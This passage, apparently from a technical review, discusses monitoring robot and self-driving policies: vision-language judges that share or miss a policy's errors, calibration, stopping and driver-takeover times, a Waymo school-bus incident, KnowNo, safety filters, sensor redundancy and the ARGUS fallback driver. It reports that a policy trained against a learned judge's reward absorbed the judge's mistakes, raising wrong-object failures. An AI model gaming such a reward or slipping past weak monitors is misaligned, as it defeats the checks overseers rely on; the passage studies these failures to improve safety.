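A judge built on a network similar to the policy's could make the same errors. I-FailSense starts from PaliGemma 2, the successor to the vision-language model inside π0. If both networks confuse dark red with brown, the judge will confirm the policy's mistake. The shared origin matters less when the policy recognises both mugs but takes the blue one because of a bias it learned in training, since the judge has not learned that bias.

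No one seems to have directly measured how often a judge misses the errors of a policy built on a related model. Navasardyan and colleagues measured how much two judges' errors overlap by dividing the number of runs both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The ratio was 0.40 for two sizes of Qwen3-VL and 0.26 for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o. If the judges' errors were independent, the ratios would be about 0.20 and 0.17. Related models therefore seem to share more errors than unrelated ones, though the unrelated pair also shared more than chance would produce. In the same test, a majority vote of the three best judges scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best judge alone.

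### Confident mistakes

Judge models can also mark a failed attempt as a success when the images clearly show the failure. In another FailBench example, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later image. The judge, Gemma 4, wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. In the samples that Navasardyan and colleagues read, Gemma often mentioned a doubt but then concluded that the robot had succeeded. Its wrong answers came with more text on average than its right ones, so longer reasoning did not prevent errors.

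How often the second model passes a failure varies widely between systems. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, calculates that the judge in the robot simulator RoboTwin 2.0 passed 61 of 101 failed runs. Another system in the survey passed only 6.7% of failed checkpoints.

Stronger models can also fail to use their own observations when judging a run. Guan and colleagues separately asked their judges whether the gripper was still holding the cube, which would mean that the task had failed. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the answer had little or no measurable connection with the verdict, but Claude Opus 5.5 was less likely to pass a run when it answered yes.

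Judges' probabilities can also be unreliable. RoboJev's expected calibration error was 0.032 on the low-cost arm and 0.148 in other laboratories, where its probabilities were often too low. A threshold set in one laboratory may therefore need adjusting in another.

A policy can learn a judge's mistakes if developers use the judge's verdicts as a reward in training. The survey cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which training against a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 percentage points but also raised wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of success instead, wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

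## What happens after an alarm

An alarm helps only if something can act better than the policy in the time left. A robot arm can usually just freeze, but a car or a fast mobile robot keeps moving while the response takes effect.

### Stopping

The stopping distance of Or's warehouse robot comes from a general formula:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ is the delay before braking starts, $a$ is the deceleration and $d_{\text{margin}}$ is some spare distance. Dividing by the speed gives the warning time, which is how long before reaching the obstacle at its present speed the machine needs the alarm:

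$$t_{\text{warn}} = \tau + \frac{v}{2a} + \frac{d_{\text{margin}}}{v}.$$

The first row below is for the warehouse robot at 1.2 metres a second. The other rows use assumed but realistic values for a car at 120 km/h with a 5-metre margin.

| Case | Delay | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | 0.25 s | 1.6 m/s² | 0.95 m | 0.8 s |
| Car brakes by itself, dry road | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 101 m | 3.0 s |
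| Car brakes by itself, wet road | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 161 m | 4.8 s |
| Driver has to take over, dry road | 2.72 s | 7 m/s² | 175 m | 5.3 s |

The time a detector takes to compute its verdict adds to the delay. The judge model RoboJev takes 0.26 seconds, during which the warehouse robot travels another 0.3 metres and the car another 9 metres. Guardian takes 4.3 seconds when it writes out its reasoning. In that time the car travels another 143 metres, which is more than its full stopping distance on a dry road.

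Stopping can also be dangerous. If a car on a motorway brakes hard and the driver behind follows at a distance of one second but needs 1.5 seconds to react, the second car will hit the first even if both brake equally well. The stopped car is also an obstacle for other cars in the lane. Pulling over onto the shoulder is safer, but the car then has to steer using perception that may be wrong, given the alarm. Robot arms have similar problems on a smaller scale, since coffee keeps flowing if an arm freezes while pouring it.

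### Handing over to the driver

Takeover time is the interval between a car's request for help and the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines that input as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. It cites a 2019 analysis of 520 cases in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a car that allows only the average time will leave many of them with too little.

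An alert becomes less useful very quickly as it gets later. If the car is travelling at 120 km/h on a dry road and the driver needs 2.72 seconds to start braking, an alert 5 seconds before a stationary obstacle reduces the impact speed to 25 km/h. With an alert 4 seconds before, the car hits the obstacle at 82 km/h, and with 3 seconds, at 113 km/h. With 2.7 seconds, the driver has not touched the brake before the impact. NHTSA found that Tesla's system often gave no alert until immediately before a crash, so those alerts were almost useless.

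The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommend asking the driver to take over 5 to 15 seconds before the car reaches its limit. On average, that leaves about 6 seconds after the driver has responded. Much earlier requests bring little further benefit, and drivers may dismiss them as false alarms.

Some production cars warn the driver only about two seconds ahead, or less. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, drove two cars with driver assistance around a test track. On bends, the lane warning came on and the lane-keeping function switched off at the same moment, 0.4 to 0.8 seconds before the cars left the lane. One car also recognised a stationary pedestrian and sounded a warning about two seconds before it would have hit them, but did not slow down.

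The same paper reconstructs a crash from October 2022, in which a car took a motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing. The driver assistance system stopped steering 2.4 seconds before impact and shut down completely 1.75 seconds before it, without any alert. The driver began to brake and steer with 0.75 seconds left, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h.

Li and colleagues conclude that a driver needs at least 4.12 seconds to take over when something blocks the road. They got this figure by adding the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds to the 1.40 seconds that their professional test drivers had left before a collision. A minimum based on an average is too short for slower drivers, so the real minimum is probably higher.

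Measurements from ordinary driving show that danger often peaks after the handover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 recorded takeovers by 364 drivers. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing in on a vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the handover. The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, because a closing gap keeps shrinking until someone brakes hard enough. The car therefore needs some safety margin left when it hands over.

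In a silent failure, the driver gets no request to take over. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people complete five drives each in a simulator. Near the end of the last drive, the car did not respond to a speed limit sign or a construction barrier in its lane, while the display still showed the system as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.79 seconds from the sign to the barrier. Three drivers hit the barrier, although a camera-based system had monitored their gaze throughout and warned them whenever they looked away for too long.

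About half of the participants had driven a version that regularly announced situations it could not handle and asked them to take over. They reacted sooner to the unannounced failure than the other group did, and the difference was statistically significant. One of these 23 drivers crashed, compared with two of the 22 others, but that difference is too small to mean anything. If regular requests keep drivers alert, a system that improves and makes fewer requests may leave them less ready for its rare silent failures.

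A display can help drivers notice mistakes without a failure detector. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a windscreen display that draws a box around every object the car has detected and a line along its planned path. If a pedestrian has no box, or the line runs through them, the driver can see the mistake even though the car has not registered one. In a simulator study with 48 people, showing the detected objects improved drivers' awareness of the situation most. The display helps only if the driver is looking at the road, and supervision without a display has the same weakness.

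### Asking a person elsewhere

A driverless car can ask for remote assistance, advice from a person elsewhere who does not steer it. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, asked for it in the right situation and for the right reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant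 in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The car stopped correctly and sent a human the right question, but the human's answer was wrong and the car acted on it. A better failure detector would not have changed the outcome. The NTSB has not said why the answer was wrong and is still investigating.

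The car could have treated the answer as evidence instead of as permission. For example, take a car that considers it 70% likely that the signals are active, and assistants who answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.05}{0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95} = 11\%.$$

Waiting for the bus to leave might take a minute. An 11% chance of being wrong is a good reason to wait or ask a second person when children are crossing.

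Researchers have worked more on when a robot should ask than on what it should do with the answer. The best-known method is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). A language model proposes several possible next actions and assigns each a probability $p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the situation and $y$ an option. KnowNo then uses conformal prediction, the method that sets alarm thresholds from past runs. For each past task with a known right answer, it computes how much probability the model failed to give that answer, and it takes a high quantile $\hat q$ of these values. In a new situation it keeps the options

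$$C(x) = \{\, y : p(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}.$$

If only one option remains in the set, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person. When new tasks resemble the past ones, the set contains the right option at least as often as the developer specified, for example 90% of the time.

With $\hat q = 0.7$, an option needs a probability of at least 0.3 to stay in the set. If someone asks for "the mug" and the model gives 0.48 to the red one and 0.44 to the blue one, both stay in and the robot asks which one the person wants. If someone asks for the red mug and the model gives it 0.93, the robot goes ahead. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) builds on this method. Before the model chooses, it retrieves similar past tasks with explanations of which options were acceptable. This is meant to make its probabilities more accurate, so the robot asks fewer unnecessary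 questions.

Both methods deal with doubt about the plan, so if the planner correctly selects the red mug and the policy then reaches for the blue one, the robot never asks the person. They also rely on the person to answer correctly, which did not happen in Austin.

### Limiting motion by rule

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and needs no one to answer a question. Engineers write the limits as constraints $c_k(a, s) \le 0$ on the action $a$ in the estimated state $s$ of the world. If the policy proposes $a_t$, the filter carries out the closest action that satisfies all of them:

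$$\tilde a_t = \arg\min_{a} \lVert a - a_t \rVert \quad \text{such that } c_k(a, s_t) \le 0 \text{ for every } k.$$

If the hand is 1 centimetre above the table and the policy commands it to move 3 centimetres forward and 4 centimetres down, the filter changes the command to 3 forward and 1 down. The filter doesn't change an action that satisfies every constraint, such as a smooth reach for the blue mug.

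Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, demonstrated the same gap in a driving simulator. They corrupted the high-level commands so that the car would skip a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or run out of fuel, and ran each monitor 108 times:

| Monitor | Detected the fault | Completed the mission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
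| Three monitors of driving safety only | 0% | 40 to 48% |
| Checks the mission's rules now | 41% | 44% |
| Predicts whether the mission can still succeed | 59% | 73% |

The zeros for the driving-safety monitors follow almost directly from the test's design, which gives these monitors no information about the mission. The monitor in the third row detected 41% of the faults but led to no more completed missions than having no monitor, because it often intervened too late to recover. The best monitor worked because Tsai and Hariri had written the mission down as a list of checkpoints, forbidden areas and a fuel limit.

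Filters also depend on the estimated state $s_t$. A cautious version of the filter requires the constraints to hold for every state within the range of error. If the nearest pallet appears to be 1.2 metres away, give or take 0.3, the filter assumes 0.9 metres, which is too short for the warehouse robot to stop. But this margin does not help if the perception system has missed the pallet completely, just as with the outdated map.

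### A sensor that fails differently

A filter that uses the same cameras as the policy can fail at the same time, as Tesla's visibility detector may have done in glare. A different type of sensor can catch some of these errors. Radar measures distance with radio waves and is largely unaffected by glare and fog. Lidar uses laser pulses and works in the dark.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how independent the two sensors' failures are. If a camera misses 1 hazard in 1,000, a radar misses 1 in 100, and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same hazard 1 time in 100,000. If heavy rain makes both fail on 1 hazard in 10,000, the combined rate is at least ten times as high, and improving either sensor in good weather will barely lower it.

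An extra sensor costs money, has to stay aligned with the others, and needs software to combine the readings. The main technical objection is that sensors can disagree, an argument Elon Musk has used to defend Tesla's reliance on cameras. Suppose the radar indicates an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle has the false alarms of both, while one that brakes only when both do has the misses of both, about 1.1% in the example, which is much worse than the camera alone. This is a good objection to either fixed rule. But a disagreement also reveals that one reading is wrong, which a car with only one kind of sensor could not detect by comparison. Slowing down then gives the car time to determine which reading is wrong.

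Additional sensors do not guarantee that a car will recognise an obstacle. Both cars in the track tests by Li and colleagues had radar as well as cameras, but neither recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box at 60 km/h.

Radar could not tell the two mugs apart because they differ only in colour. A barcode on each mug and a reader in the gripper would be a cheap way to distinguish them, as long as someone has labelled every object the robot might have to fetch. That is realistic in a warehouse but much less so in a kitchen.

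### Taking over from a driving policy

A car can also switch to a simpler automatic driver. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for end-to-end driving policies. A separate network turns the camera images into a map of the surroundings. The monitor uses the map and the policy's planned path to predict where the car and other road users will be over the next three seconds. It checks for three hazards: a collision, a missed stop signal, and a car that has stopped where it should not. The first two trigger a takeover only if they appear in most of the latest few predictions, so a single bad frame has no effect.

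The replacement driver plans a route around obstacles and sets its speed with a standard formula for following traffic:

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v_0$ is the desired speed, $s$ the gap to whatever is ahead, $\Delta v$ the closing speed, and $s^*$ the target gap. The car slows down as $s$ shrinks towards $s^*$. The policy gets control back once its own plans have looked safe for 20 predictions in a row.

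Wang and colleagues tested ARGUS on three policies (TCP, UniAD and VAD) in a driving simulator. These are averages over the three on 220 short routes full of hazards:

| | Policy alone | With ARGUS | ARGUS given the true positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed without a violation | 15% | 37% | 45% |
| Driving score (out of 100) | 42 | 65 | 71 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 9.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
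| Stalls per kilometre | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The paper's headline figure, a 150% improvement in driving score, is misleading. It averages a 54% gain on these routes with a 247% gain on a set of long routes, where scores rose from below 1 to about 2 out of 100 and no policy completed a route. The policies were also weak to begin with, so a better policy would have less room to improve.

By the paper's count, ARGUS took over before 94% of violations, and 64% of its takeovers were necessary, but collisions fell by only about half. Giving the system the true positions of all objects reduced them only a little further, so most of the remaining collisions probably had more to do with what the replacement driver could still do after taking over than with what the monitor could see.

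The replacement driver would have a harder job on a real road, because its formula assumes a comfortable braking rate of 20 metres per second squared, roughly twice what ordinary tyres can deliver. The monitor also needs 0.37 seconds to build each map, and a car at 120 km/h travels 12 metres in that time. It checks for only three hazards, so it would not raise an alarm if the policy smoothly took the wrong exit.
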